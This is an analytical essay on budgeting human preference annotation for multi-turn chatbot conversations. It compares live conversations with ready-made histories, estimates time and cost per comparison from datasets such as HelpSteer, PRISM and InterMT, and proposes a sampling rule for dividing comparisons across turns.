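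Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used this kind of filtering in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They removed 10% of tasks for disagreement and then 22% of the remainder for ties, which left 7,118 usable pairs, or about 70% of the tasks. Agreement between annotators was moderate before filtering, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It necessarily rose afterwards, to 0.878, because the filter removes disagreements.

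HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 released samples, including ties. The paper gives the average number of "context turns" for each subject but no count of samples at each turn.

| Subset | Samples | Average "context turns" | Average user messages, if a "context turn" is one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 3.2 | 2.10 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 3.6 | 2.30 |
| Code | 8,857 | 3.7 | 2.35 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 4.0 | 2.50 |
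| All | 40,476 | 3.5 | 2.25 |

The last column assumes that NVIDIA counts user and assistant messages separately, as the figures in HelpSteer2 suggest. Only about 29% of that dataset's prompts have more than one turn, yet the average over all prompts is 2.83 "turns". If only user messages counted as turns, the multi-turn prompts would average more than seven user messages each. If messages from both sides count, that average falls to about four, which is more plausible for shared chats.

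The samples average 2.25 user messages, so at most 31% of them (about 12,600) can be at turn 5 or later. If the same share of conversations continued after every turn, about 1,700 samples would be at turn 5 exactly and another 2,100 beyond it. The dataset is public, so a planner can get the actual number by counting the user messages in each sample.

### The cost in seconds

The following times are invented for illustration, and a planner should replace them with times from a pilot.

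| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Write a user message | 40 s |
| Read a user message | 5 s |
| Read an assistant reply | 20 s |
| Judge two replies | 20 s |

Suppose an annotator holds a conversation and ranks two replies at every turn. Each turn takes 40 seconds of writing, 40 seconds of reading and 20 seconds of judging, so a comparison takes 100 seconds. The annotator has already read the history, so the time per comparison stays the same as the conversation gets longer.

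With a ready-made history, an annotator at turn t reads t user messages, t − 1 earlier replies and the two new replies, then judges. The total is

5t + 20(t − 1) + 40 + 20 = 65 + 25(t − 1) seconds.

| Turn | Ranking every turn: time for the comparison at this turn | Ranking every turn: total time to get this far | Ranking only the final turn of a ready-made history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 s | 100 s | 65 s |
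| 2 | 100 s | 200 s | 90 s |
| 3 | 100 s | 300 s | 115 s |
| 5 | 100 s | 500 s | 165 s |
| 10 | 100 s | 1,000 s | 290 s |

Ready-made histories are better for a planner who wants only turn-5 comparisons, since each comparison takes 165 seconds instead of 500. But ranking every turn in those 500 seconds also produces a comparison at each of turns 1 to 4. Collecting the same five comparisons from ready-made histories would take 65 + 90 + 115 + 140 + 165 = 575 seconds. If the earlier comparisons are useful too, ranking every turn takes about 13% less time.

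The calculations so far assume that every conversation reaches turn 5. If people drop out as they did in PRISM, conversations average 3.4 turns, and about 20% reach turn 5 under the constant-rate forecast. The average conversation then takes 340 seconds, so the project spends 340 / 0.20 = 1,700 seconds on each turn-5 comparison, ten times as long as with a ready-made history. If 17% reach turn 5, the share Tannenbaum counted in the PRISM files, it spends 2,000 seconds.

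Those 1,700 seconds produce about 17 comparisons, with roughly five at turn 1, five at turn 2, three at turn 3, two at turn 4, and one or two after turn 5. Collecting the same mix from ready-made histories would take about 1,800 seconds. Attrition therefore makes ranking every turn inefficient only for a planner who has little use for the earlier comparisons. A planner who already has plenty of turn-1 data, as most do, is closer to the case where the choice is between 165 seconds and 1,700.

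In one hybrid design, an annotator holds a live conversation but sees a choice of replies only at turn 5. This takes 340 seconds, and ranking the other four turns adds only 40 seconds per comparison. A team already paying for live conversations should therefore almost always rank every turn.

The other hybrid uses a ready-made conversation with two replies at each turn. The annotator reads through it once and judges each pair along the way, which takes 65 seconds per comparison, or 325 seconds for all five turns. This is less time than either of the main methods takes. Because the user's next message is already written, the conversation has to continue from a reply chosen in advance, so the annotator will sometimes see it continue from the worse reply.

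*InterMT* resembles this hybrid, but its annotators also choose between the rounds of two conversations. Once the conversations have diverged, those choices no longer compare sibling replies.

### Where the two methods break even

If writing a user message takes w seconds, ranking every turn costs w + 60 seconds per comparison. It costs the same as a ready-made history at turn t when

w = 5 + 25(t − 1).

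At turn 5 the break-even writing time is 105 seconds. This figure sets the average comparison from a live conversation against one at turn 5, which slightly favors the live conversation because most of its comparisons are at earlier turns. The break-even time falls to 55 seconds for one comparison at each of turns 1 to 5, and to 47 seconds for the mix of turns that PRISM's drop-out would produce.

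The assumed 40 seconds is only just below these thresholds, so waiting 15 seconds per turn for the replies to appear would cancel the advantage of ranking every turn in a five-turn conversation. PRISM's software allowed each model up to 30 seconds.

Longer replies, by contrast, favor having the person who has already read the conversation continue it. Replies in HelpSteer3-Preference average 1,695 characters, or about 280 words, which takes around 70 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If every reply were that long, the break-even writing time for one comparison at each of turns 1 to 5 would rise from 55 seconds to 155. Few people need that long to type a follow-up question, so continuing the conversation usually takes less time.

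Ranking several turns per conversation also saves time when each comparison needs more than one judgement. Suppose three people must judge each comparison. After one annotator has held a five-turn conversation, two others can read it from the beginning and judge all five pairs, taking 325 seconds each. The total, including the first annotator's time, is 1,150 seconds. If the five comparisons used separate ready-made histories, three people would have to read each one, and the total would be 1,725 seconds.

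HelpSteer's standards require several judgements for each usable comparison. In HelpSteer2, an average of 3.41 people annotated each sample. If about 70% of pairs survive filtering, a usable comparison takes about 4.9 judgements, or 800 seconds at turn 5. The true figure was probably higher, since Wang and colleagues report that the vendor and the researchers together discarded about half of all HelpSteer2 annotations. At that discard rate, keeping three judgements per pair and then losing 22% of pairs to ties would take about 7.7 judgements, or 1,260 seconds at turn 5. By contrast, the 1,700 seconds for a live turn-5 comparison cover only one person's judgement, with no filtering.

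#### When people write the replies

Both methods need two new replies for each comparison. If people write them, the cost per comparison rises by the same amount in both methods, so the break-even writing time for a user message doesn't change. But the planner spends more on comparisons at turns they don't want. The table assumes that each reply takes ten minutes to write, that the replies in the history already exist, and that the reply writers need no extra time to read the history.

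| What the project buys | Models write the replies | People write the replies |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, ranking every turn | 100 s | 1,300 s |
| One turn-5 comparison, ready-made history | 165 s | 1,365 s |
| A five-turn conversation with every turn ranked | 500 s | 6,500 s |
| One turn-5 comparison with PRISM's drop-out | 1,700 s | 22,100 s |

The two methods are now within 5% of each other per comparison. But a comparison at turn 5 takes 23 minutes with a ready-made history and about six hours in a live conversation with drop-out. Each additional ranked turn in a live conversation also adds 640 seconds when a person writes the second reply, compared with 40 seconds when a model writes the replies.

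Human writing adds much less time when people write only a small share of the replies. People wrote 5.9% of the replies in HelpSteer2. If each of those took ten minutes to write, they would add an average of about 71 seconds to each pair.

Slow judging has a similar effect to human-written replies. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators checked facts online, rated each reply on five scales, wrote 50 to 250 words about its helpfulness and then briefly justified their preference. If that took ten minutes instead of 20 seconds, a turn-5 comparison from a ready-made history would take about 12 minutes, with less than two spent reading the history. When judging takes this long, having annotators judge turns that the project doesn't need costs much more than having them read a long conversation.

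### What PRISM paid for each rated turn

PRISM's published pay rate can be used to calculate a price per rated turn. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average, so each of the 1,500 participants earned about £10.50, for a total of about £15,750. Dividing by the 27,172 rated turns gives about £0.58 per turn. This includes pay for the opening survey but leaves out the recruitment platform's fees, the cost of running the models and the researchers' time.

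Each rated turn took 232 seconds of paid time, more than twice the 100 seconds in the cost model. The survey accounts for some of the difference. Participants also rated up to four replies at turn 1, and after each conversation they scored a list of statements about the model and wrote an average of 29 words of feedback. But Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so reading was unusually quick.

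The extra replies at turn 1 lower the price per pair to £0.27, based on about 57,900 pairs after excluding ties. The price per turn-5 comparison is much higher. If about 18% of conversations reached turn 5, PRISM has around 1,440 sibling sets there, and the whole project cost about £11 per set. At the same hourly pay, 165 seconds with a ready-made history would cost £0.41. The £11 also covers the survey and all the comparisons at other turns, so it is useful only for estimating the cost of repeating PRISM for its turn-5 data.

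Platform fees can add a third to the cost of paying annotators. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a comparison of human and model labelling of hate speech, used Prolific, as PRISM did, and paid the same hourly rate. The fee was £77.92 on top of £234 in pay. The same proportion would raise PRISM's price to £0.77 per rated turn, or about $1.03 at the exchange rate in the 2026 paper.

PRISM also paid less than some later projects. At Community Alignment's rates of $28 to $90 an hour, a 165-second comparison would cost $1.28 to $4.13.

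### Prices per comparison in 2025 and 2026

Published prices vary widely, partly because they cover different work. Lambert gives a rough market price for one human preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a large collection of preference pairs for training reward models, estimates what its team spent. That project had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), which compares ways to spend money on training data, takes its price for human annotation from a 2021 estimate.

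| Source | Unit | Human price | Model price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert | One preference | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt | Under $0.01 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | One preference pair | $0.10 to $0.70 | Not given |
| *Balancing the Budget* | One labelled example | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | One hate-speech label | $0.083 | $0.0011 |
| Kirk and colleagues | One rated turn | £0.58 before fees | Not given |

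The hate-speech labels are cheap because annotators spent only about 19 seconds of paid time on each TikTok comment, including training. Choosing between two long answers to a coding question takes far longer, so the price of those labels is a poor guide to the price of preference data. For ordinary pairs judged by people, $0.50 to a few dollars each is a reasonable starting estimate, and specialist work can cost more.

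These prices aren't broken down by turn. If a vendor quotes a price for comparing two replies to an opening message, the same comparison at turn 5 would cost about 2.5 times as much under the cost model (165 / 65). The multiplier is smaller if judging takes several minutes. A planner should also ask whether the quote includes repeated judgements and replacements for discarded pairs.

Model judgements cost so little that the length of the history hardly matters. At a cent each, a model could judge 100 pairs for the price of one $1 human comparison. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters would also cost less than a tenth of a cent per example, based on the rental price and running time in *Balancing the Budget*. Human labelling would therefore take up most of a small project's budget.

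The quality of the cheap comparisons is harder to assess than their price. *RLTHF* (2025) compares assistants trained on human labels with assistants trained on GPT-4o labels, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge how often each one beat the model it had started from. On Bai and colleagues' dataset, the assistant trained on human labels won 55.7% of the time and the one trained on GPT-4o labels won 49.2%, so the GPT-4o labels brought no improvement. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates were closer, at 60.2% with human labels and 59.2% with GPT-4o labels.

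The same experiments included a mixed method that used a reward model to help pick the 6% to 7% of pairs that most needed human labels. This did better than using human labels for the whole dataset. If a human label costs $1 and a model label $0.01, the mixed method costs about $0.07 to $0.08 per pair. GPT-4o is now old, and current models probably judge better. But these win rates cover each dataset as a whole, so they don't measure how well a model judges replies late in a conversation.

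Skywork's results also suggest that a small amount of human verification can help make a much larger dataset useful. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the reward model. After people had verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, software could curate tens of millions more, and performance rose steadily. A team short of turn-5 data might therefore have people carefully judge a few thousand turn-5 pairs, then use those to check or correct a much larger number of model judgements.

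### What the price leaves out

Ready-made histories can contain conversations that nobody would have had. Suppose a user wrote, "I found the glass you mentioned. Does the tube need replacing?" If a new model replaces the first answer with advice to buy a new tyre, the user's message no longer makes sense. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that this occasionally happens. They read about 100 randomly chosen conversations before annotation started and decided that it was too rare to be a major concern. But 100 is a small sample. If five of those conversations had been unnatural, the true share could have been from about 2% to 11%.

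Under the guidelines, annotators were to judge how well the reply handled a nonsensical start. This may help train an assistant to cope with confused users, as the researchers suggest, but that skill is different from continuing a normal conversation.

Keeping the original answers would keep the conversation coherent, but those answers came from a ChatGPT model of 2023 or 2024. The planner's current model would probably have answered differently, so annotators would be comparing replies in situations it no longer gets into. Rewriting the answers with the current model fixes this but brings back the risk that the user's follow-ups don't fit. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA used a model trained to fill in the assistant's side from the user's messages alone. That should reduce the mismatch if the model is given the user's next message when it writes each answer.

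It isn't clear how much a mismatched history distorts a comparison. *Poolwise* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from 163 multi-turn prompts in HelpSteer2. Removing everything before the last user message changed an NVIDIA reward model's score for the final reply by 1.07 on average, while removing only the earlier assistant replies changed it by 0.44. But a preference changes only if the scores of the two replies change by different amounts, and these averages don't show how often that happened.

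The HelpSteer2 ratings also show no sign that rewritten histories regularly confused the models. If they had, replies to longer prompts should have been much less helpful, but the correlation between the number of turns and helpfulness was only −0.05.

Having a model write the histories is cheaper but riskier. *TurnWise* (2026) starts from a single prompt and has a model invent the earlier turns, using paraphrases of the prompt or related questions as the user messages. The original prompt stays at the end, so a planner can keep any existing preference pair for it. A planner could therefore turn turn-1 comparisons into conversations of two to eight turns without paying for new judgements. However, whoever judged the pair never saw the invented history. If an earlier turn has already explained how to patch a tube, the reply that explains it again may no longer be the better one. Such pairs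 need a new judgement before they count as later-turn comparisons.

Even with a natural history, the annotator is judging someone else's conversation and has to guess what the user wanted, how much they already knew, and whether they would have welcomed a long answer. People who rank replies in their own conversations know all this, but they are less able to judge accuracy because people often ask about things they don't know. With ready-made histories, a project can send each question to someone qualified to judge it. HelpSteer3-Preference required relevant degrees for STEM annotators and software engineering experience for coding annotators. I expect such expertise to matter most for technical questions, and the user's own view to matter most for advice, opinions and casual chat.

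Live conversations are also biased, because continuing only from preferred replies leaves few assistant mistakes in the history. A ready-made history can include weak answers, and some of NVIDIA's probably do, since it used models of very different sizes.

The replies can also differ in how easy they are to tell apart. In PRISM, both replies after turn 1 came from the same model, while each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference came from two different models. If more of the live pairs end in ties, each usable comparison takes more time. In the five-turn example, ranking every turn takes 500 seconds, compared with 575 using ready-made histories, so it loses its advantage if its pairs are less than 87% as likely to be usable.

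A team can measure some of these differences before committing its budget. It could take 320 turn-5 pairs from live conversations, show them to outside annotators with the full history, and record how often the annotators agree with the original user. At 165 seconds per pair, this takes about 15 hours, or £132 at PRISM's hourly rate, and measures agreement to within about 5 percentage points. If the annotators agree with the original users about as often as with one another, the team has little reason to pay for live conversations just to get the user's own opinion.

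## Dividing a labelling budget across turns

With ready-made histories, a planner can buy comparisons at any turn and must decide how many to buy at each. The obvious target is the mix of turns in real use. If half of the replies users receive answer an opening message, turn 1 should get about half the weight in any overall measure of the assistant's performance.

### Where users' replies fall

Every conversation has one first turn, so turn 1's share of all replies is 1 divided by the average number of turns. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists this average for several public collections of chat logs. Its own collection has 142,808 conversations that people shared by public link from five chat products, up to October 2025. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,155 conversations for *ThoughtTrace*, in which recruited participants worked on tasks they chose themselves.

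| Collection | Average turns | Turn 1's share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1.61 | 62% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.02 | 50% |
| ThoughtTrace | 4.0 | 25% |
| ShareChat, all products | 4.62 | 22% |
| ShareChat, ChatGPT only | 5.28 | 19% |
| ShareChat, Perplexity only | 1.41 | 71% |

How each collection was made explains part of this range. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M came from public demonstration sites, where many visitors probably typed one message to try a model. People who share a conversation tend to pick one they found worthwhile, and these are longer. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found that only 27.7% of an early set of shared ChatGPT conversations ended after one exchange, while Jin and colleagues give 67% for LMSYS-Chat-1M. The true share of single-exchange conversations for a general assistant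 is probably between the shares in these two kinds of log. The product also matters, since people use Perplexity mostly as a search engine and often leave after one answer.

A few very long conversations can distort the figure. The median shared ChatGPT conversation has two turns, but the average is 5.28 because some run to hundreds of turns. A planner could count only the first 20 turns of each conversation, so that one very long chat doesn't outweigh hundreds of short ones. Filtering also has a large effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports an average of 3.3 exchanges for the WildChat conversations in its analysis, which would lower turn 1's share from 62% to 30%.

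In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 33% of conversations continue past the first turn, and later turns average 1.02 per conversation across all conversations. If a constant share of conversations continues after each later turn, that share is 68%. About 50% of replies then fall at turn 1, 27% at turns 2 and 3, and 23% from turn 4 onward. Rounded to 50%, 30% and 20%, these are reasonable default budget shares for a planner who has no logs.

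### Whether later-turn comparisons improve models

Turn-1 comparisons are the cheapest, but buying only those probably wouldn't fully teach a model to handle later turns, because later messages depend on earlier ones. Tannenbaum searched PRISM's user messages for explicit requirements such as a budget or a location. In conversations with two user messages, the last one left out a kind of requirement stated earlier 26% of the time. With five or more, the figure was 71%. A reply at turn 5 can therefore fail because it exceeds a budget the user gave earlier, and turn-1 comparisons can't test for this.

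Some later messages resemble opening ones. In ThoughtTrace, about 17% of user messages after the first were completely new requests, and 76% extended the earlier task. Turn-1 comparisons should cover the new requests fairly well.

Current models still have room to improve on multi-turn tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) gave eight models the same tasks either all at once or spread over several turns, and spreading them out lowered average accuracy by 36 percentage points. The best models have largely closed the gap on coding tasks, where GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition.

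He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested whether preference data with earlier turns trains a better assistant. They divided user prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations into those with earlier turns and those without. A model scored several replies to each prompt from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the scores to form preference pairs, then trained an eight-billion-parameter assistant on the pairs with DPO. Prompts with earlier turns raised the assistant's second-turn score by 0.7 on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short conversations that a model grades, but did not improve its results on single-turn tests.

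That gain of 0.7 is probably very small, since He and colleagues convert MT-Bench grades to a 100-point scale for their averages and call the gain marginal. It is hard to be sure, though, because MT-Bench grades originally run from 1 to 10. On that scale, 0.7 would be almost as much as the assistant gained from all its preference training in another of their experiments, where it went from 6.38 to 7.20. They repeated several of their experiments with a different scoring model or different prompts, but not the one on turns. MT-Bench also stops at the second turn, so the result does not cover turn 5.

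*TurnWise* reports a clearer benefit from adding preference pairs with synthetic earlier turns to the training data for Olmo 3 7B, an open model. GPT-4.1 compared the model's reply at the end of a conversation with the model's reply to the same request asked alone. If the model handled both equally well, the late reply would win 50% of the time. It won 35.0% of the time without the multi-turn pairs, 41.2% with 10,000 added conversations, and 44.2% with 20,000 from a slightly different mix. Scores on single-turn tests of knowledge and instruction-following barely changed.

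These results probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because the test conversations were built much like the training conversations. The researchers also added the multi-turn pairs without removing any existing data. A planner with a fixed budget has to give up some turn-1 comparisons to pay for later ones, and the experiment doesn't show how that would affect performance. Still, the published recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) includes only 10,000 synthetic multi-turn prompts, less than 5% of its preference data.

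Research on reasoning problems gives mixed evidence on whether to train models over several turns. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained over several attempts were no better at solving problems over several attempts than models trained on single attempts, and were worse when they had only one. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training on single attempts made models tend to repeat wrong answers. When one such model failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time in nearly 70% of cases. Both papers used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about preferences between chat replies.

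On balance, a modest share of later-turn pairs seems to help at later turns without much harm at turn 1. But models produced the preferences in both AIR and *TurnWise*, so human comparisons might help more or less than these did.

### Ways to spread the effort

The simplest change is to vary the number of replies at each turn. Suppose each extra reply adds 20 seconds of reading and 20 seconds of judging. A live three-turn conversation with two replies per turn takes 300 seconds, and showing four replies at one of the turns raises this to 380. Three of the five adjacent judgements then fall at that turn, and the total time is the same whether it is turn 1, as in PRISM, or turn 3.

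Showing more replies at turn 1 lets the conversation continue from a better one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of four replies is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two is 0.56 above. But the later comparisons then have better histories than ordinary users get, since users see only one reply at each turn.

Continuing one reply per turn spreads comparisons evenly over the turns. The nine-message line, for example, reached turn 3, while the branching tree did not. If the continued reply is always the preferred one, the histories contain few mistakes. A project can fix this by continuing the rejected reply with 20% probability at each turn. By turn 5, 59% of the conversations would have at least one rejected reply in their history. The software should record each random choice so that analysts can separate histories that contain a rejected reply from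 those that don't.

With a quota for each turn, the project stops ranking at a turn once it has enough comparisons there. In a live conversation, the annotator then sees only one reply at that turn, which saves about 40 of the 100 seconds. But a project may push people to keep talking just to fill its quota for turn 5, and get follow-ups that nobody would naturally write. It could ask annotators to mark where they would have stopped. The quota should also count opening messages, because otherwise a few large trees could fill it.

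Starting from ready-made histories lets the planner control the turn directly, but the way the conversations are cut affects how often each turn is sampled. Li and colleagues cut each conversation at a uniformly random turn, which favours early turns. If half the conversations in a log have one turn and half have five, turn 1 accounts for a third of the replies but would receive 60% of the cuts. To match real use, the planner should sample uniformly from all the turns in the log.

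Simulated users can produce long conversations without paid writers, but they are an imperfect substitute for real users. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated customers of a support assistant at the bank Nubank and found that their conversations were moderately similar. The simulation was still useful for its purpose, since scores from simulated conversations tracked scores from real ones across four versions of the assistant. A planner who wants natural conversations at turn 4 needs a closer resemblance to real users. Jin and colleagues found that leading models had difficulty inferring what users were thinking, which determines what a user asks next.

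Finally, models can label the easy pairs and leave the rest to people. But the easy pairs may mostly come from turn 1. If models label turn 1 and people label turn 5, a difference between the two turns may only reflect who did the labelling. Having both models and people label a few hundred pairs at each turn would show how far their labels differ. *InterMT* reports that models agreed with human annotators about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations. These were 2025 models judging conversations that contained images, so current models may do better on text, but it would be unwise to assume that they are equally reliable at every turn.

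### How InterMT grew its conversations

*InterMT* set in advance how widely each turn would branch. It started with 15,604 opening questions. At each turn, models wrote ten possible follow-up questions, and the software kept one to three. Models then wrote more than ten possible answers to each follow-up, and the software kept two to four.

Each round multiplies the number of paths through a tree by the number of follow-ups kept times the number of answers kept. At the lowest settings, one follow-up and two answers, the number of paths doubles each round and reaches 8 after three rounds. At the highest settings, three follow-ups and four answers, it grows twelvefold each round and reaches 1,728. Trees of that size would be too expensive for people to judge, so the researchers pruned them first. They filtered out poor or irrelevant images and answers that didn't fit the rest of the conversation,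 then selected paths for quality, coherence and variety.

Each opening question produced at least eight conversations, or about 125,000 in total. Pruning left 52,600 of them, at most 42%. About 22,000 of those had five or more turns, so this collection has far more long conversations than most. Because pruning came before annotation, people spent no time annotating conversations that would be discarded. However, pruning also removed many of the conversations that had gone wrong, and a reward model needs some of those in its training data.

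Thirty full-time annotators then judged the conversations at two levels. For each turn, they rated how well the text and images matched, the quality of the images, the quality of the text, and how well the answer fit the conversation so far. For each whole conversation, they rated:

- awareness of earlier context
- helpfulness and completeness
- recognition of the crucial steps
- consistency between text and images throughout
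- consistency of style

The project collected 32,459 sets of human annotations in this way. The total covers both levels, so it is not a count of sibling comparisons and can't be compared directly with the totals for PRISM or Community Alignment.

Models trained on the turn-level judgements captured human preferences better than models trained directly on the conversation-level ones, which supports paying for judgements at each turn. The researchers also trained models on only the first few turns and tested them on the rest. Training on more turns improved predictions about later turns, but the benefit shrank as conversations got longer.

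If the same holds for text conversations, turn-3 comparisons could replace some turn-5 ones. Using the earlier figures of 115 seconds for a turn-3 comparison and 165 for a turn-5 one, the turn-3 comparison is the better use of annotation time if it improves the model at turn 5 at least 70% as much as a turn-5 comparison does. *InterMT* doesn't measure that percentage, and models wrote both sides of its conversations.

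### A rule from survey sampling

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they divide interviews between regions that differ in size and in travel costs. Here the regions are groups of turns. For each group, let W be its share of real use, σ the variability of the result from one comparison to the next, c the cost of a comparison, and n the number of comparisons bought. If the planner wants to estimate the reward model's average accuracy in real use, the variance of the estimate is

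the sum over all groups of W²σ² / n.

One more comparison in a group lowers the variance by about W²σ² / n². Dividing by c gives the reduction per second of labelling. If this were higher in one group than in another, the planner could reduce the error by moving time to that group. At the best division it is therefore equal in every group, which means that

n is proportional to W × σ / √c.

Turns at which the assistant performs differently should go in separate groups. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, suggests giving turn 1 its own group. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the third. GPT-4o and Gemini dropped sharply at the second question and then levelled off, but a Llama model kept getting worse.

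The table applies the rule to the default shares, assuming equal variability in every group. It uses the costs for ready-made histories, with the average of the turn-2 and turn-3 costs for the middle group and the turn-5 cost for all turns from 4 onward.

| Turns | Share of use (W) | Cost (c) | W / √c | Share of comparisons | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 65 s | 0.0620 | 57.8% | 41.8% |
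| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 102.5 s | 0.0296 | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| 4 onward | 0.2 | 165 s | 0.0156 | 14.5% | 26.7% |

Later turns cost more to label, so their share of the comparisons is smaller than their share of real use. The adjustment is mild because the rule divides by the square root of the cost rather than the cost itself.

The exact split turns out not to matter much. The next table compares several ways to spend 100 hours of labelling.

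| Division | Turn 1 | Turns 2 and 3 | Turn 4 onward | Variance compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 2,316 | 1,107 | 582 | 1.00 |
| In proportion to use | 1,870 | 1,122 | 748 | 1.04 |
| At least 900 from turn 4 onward | 1,856 | 887 | 900 | 1.09 |
| Equal numbers | 1,083 | 1,083 | 1,083 | 1.36 |
| 90%, 7% and 3% | 4,588 | 357 | 153 | 2.20 |

Matching real use raises the variance by only 4%. Collecting almost everything at turn 1 more than doubles it, even though this yields the most comparisons. The third row is probably the best choice for many teams. With 582 comparisons from turn 4 onward, a team can measure an accuracy of 70% on those turns to within 3.7 percentage points. With 900, the margin narrows to 3 points, and the overall variance rises by 9%.

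#### What changes the answer

The shares of use affect the split much more than the costs do. For a product where 25% of replies are at turn 1, 35% at turns 2 and 3, and 40% later, the rule gives about a third of the comparisons to each group. A planner should therefore put more effort into getting good usage figures than into timing each task to the second. The planner can also give a group extra weight if mistakes there do more harm.

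Equal variability is a fairly safe assumption when the goal is to measure accuracy. For a reward model with accuracy p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.40 at 80% accuracy and 0.49 at 60%. If accuracy fell from 80% at turn 1 to 70% at turn 2 and 60% at turn 3, the rule's shares would change only to 54%, 30% and 17%.

Noisy labels are a bigger concern. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, clinicians' labels for the final turn had an agreement score of 0.64 out of 1. When the clinicians labelled every turn of the same conversations, the score was about 0.03, and the researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis. These labels were for single replies, not comparisons, but no division of the budget can make up for judgements that are close to random. A small pilot should first measure agreement in each group of turns, and the formula should use the cost of a usable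 comparison.

In live conversations, the planner can't buy each group separately, as the rule assumes, because anyone who reaches turn 4 has already passed through turns 1 to 3. If people continue as they did in PRISM and rank two replies at every turn, 1,000 conversations give 1,000 comparisons at turn 1 (29%), about 1,580 at turns 2 and 3 (47%), and about 810 at later turns (24%). Adding about 2,200 separate turn-1 pairs, at 65 seconds each, would bring the mix close to the rule's.

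The rule minimises the error in an average, so it is a good way to design a test set. For training data it is only a starting point, because it doesn't guarantee the best reward model. It treats each group as a separate source of information, whereas a reward model can apply what it learns at one turn to another. If training on turn-1 pairs already made the model accurate at turn 5, more turn-5 pairs would add little, however common that turn was in real use. But if the model kept making one particular mistake at later turns, a few hundred comparisons there might improve it more than thousands at turn 1.

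### Choosing the next comparison as the data come in

The rule divides the budget before labelling starts, whereas active learning uses the current reward model to help choose what people label next. A common method is to pick pairs where the model is unsure. If the model gives one reply a probability p of winning, the label's information about the difference in scores is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%, so a pair at 50% is nearly three times as informative as one at 90%.

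Optimal design, an older branch of statistics, is used to choose the set of comparisons that is most useful for estimating everything the model has to learn. Suppose a reward model scores replies by their length and by whether they contradict something the assistant said earlier. Comparisons at turn 1 provide no information about how much contradictions matter, because the assistant has not yet said anything that a reply could contradict. An optimal design would therefore include later turns even if they were rare and expensive.

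A serious weakness of picking the most uncertain pairs is that a model can be unsure because two replies are equally good. He and colleagues found that pairs one point apart on their ten-point scale trained a worse assistant than pairs two or three points apart. Pairs at least four points apart did worse still. In a dataset like PRISM, where replies after turn 1 tended to be alike, selecting by uncertainty might spend most of the budget on later turns just because the replies there are similar. It is safer to divide the budget between turns first, then use the model to choose pairs within each turn. The test set should still be a random sample, since accuracy on unusually hard pairs would understate accuracy in real use.

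*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in a learned reward model and uses that bound to guide which data to collect next, based on what the model has already learned.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider how to divide a fixed budget between two kinds of human judgement. Two AI models have each guessed a label for every item. A person can either say which guess is closer to the true label (a preference), at a cost of 1, or work out the true label, at a higher cost ρ. The true label also reveals which guess was closer. With ρ = 5 and a budget of 1,000, a team could buy 200 true labels, or 100 true labels and 500 preferences.

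The method starts with a small set of fully labelled items and uses it to estimate how much each kind of judgement would reduce the final error. It then sets each remaining item's probabilities of getting a true label, a preference or nothing to minimise the variance within the budget. Some true labels are always necessary, because preferences alone can't correct an error that both models share. Whether to buy preferences as well depends on how much information they provide for their price.

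Dong and colleagues tested the method on politeness ratings of online requests, where it estimated the link between hedging words and politeness more precisely than simpler strategies. They derived the preferences in that test from existing human scores, by checking which model's guess was closer, rather than asking people for them. The method can use an item's features, so a team could in principle include the turn number, with a careful expert judgement in place of the true label.

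Neither of these papers addresses how to divide comparisons between the turns of a conversation, and no published experiment seems to have tested this with a fixed labelling budget. A team could do so by training three reward models, each on 100 hours of labelling: one on turn-1 pairs only, one on the rule's mix and one on equal numbers of pairs from each group. The three training sets can share many of their comparisons, so together they would take about 181 hours to label. A test set with 900 comparisons per group would take another 83 hours. At PRISM's hourly rate, all this labelling would cost about £2,400 before fees. If two of the models disagreed on a fifth of the test pairs, the team could detect a difference in accuracy of about 3 percentage points in each group.
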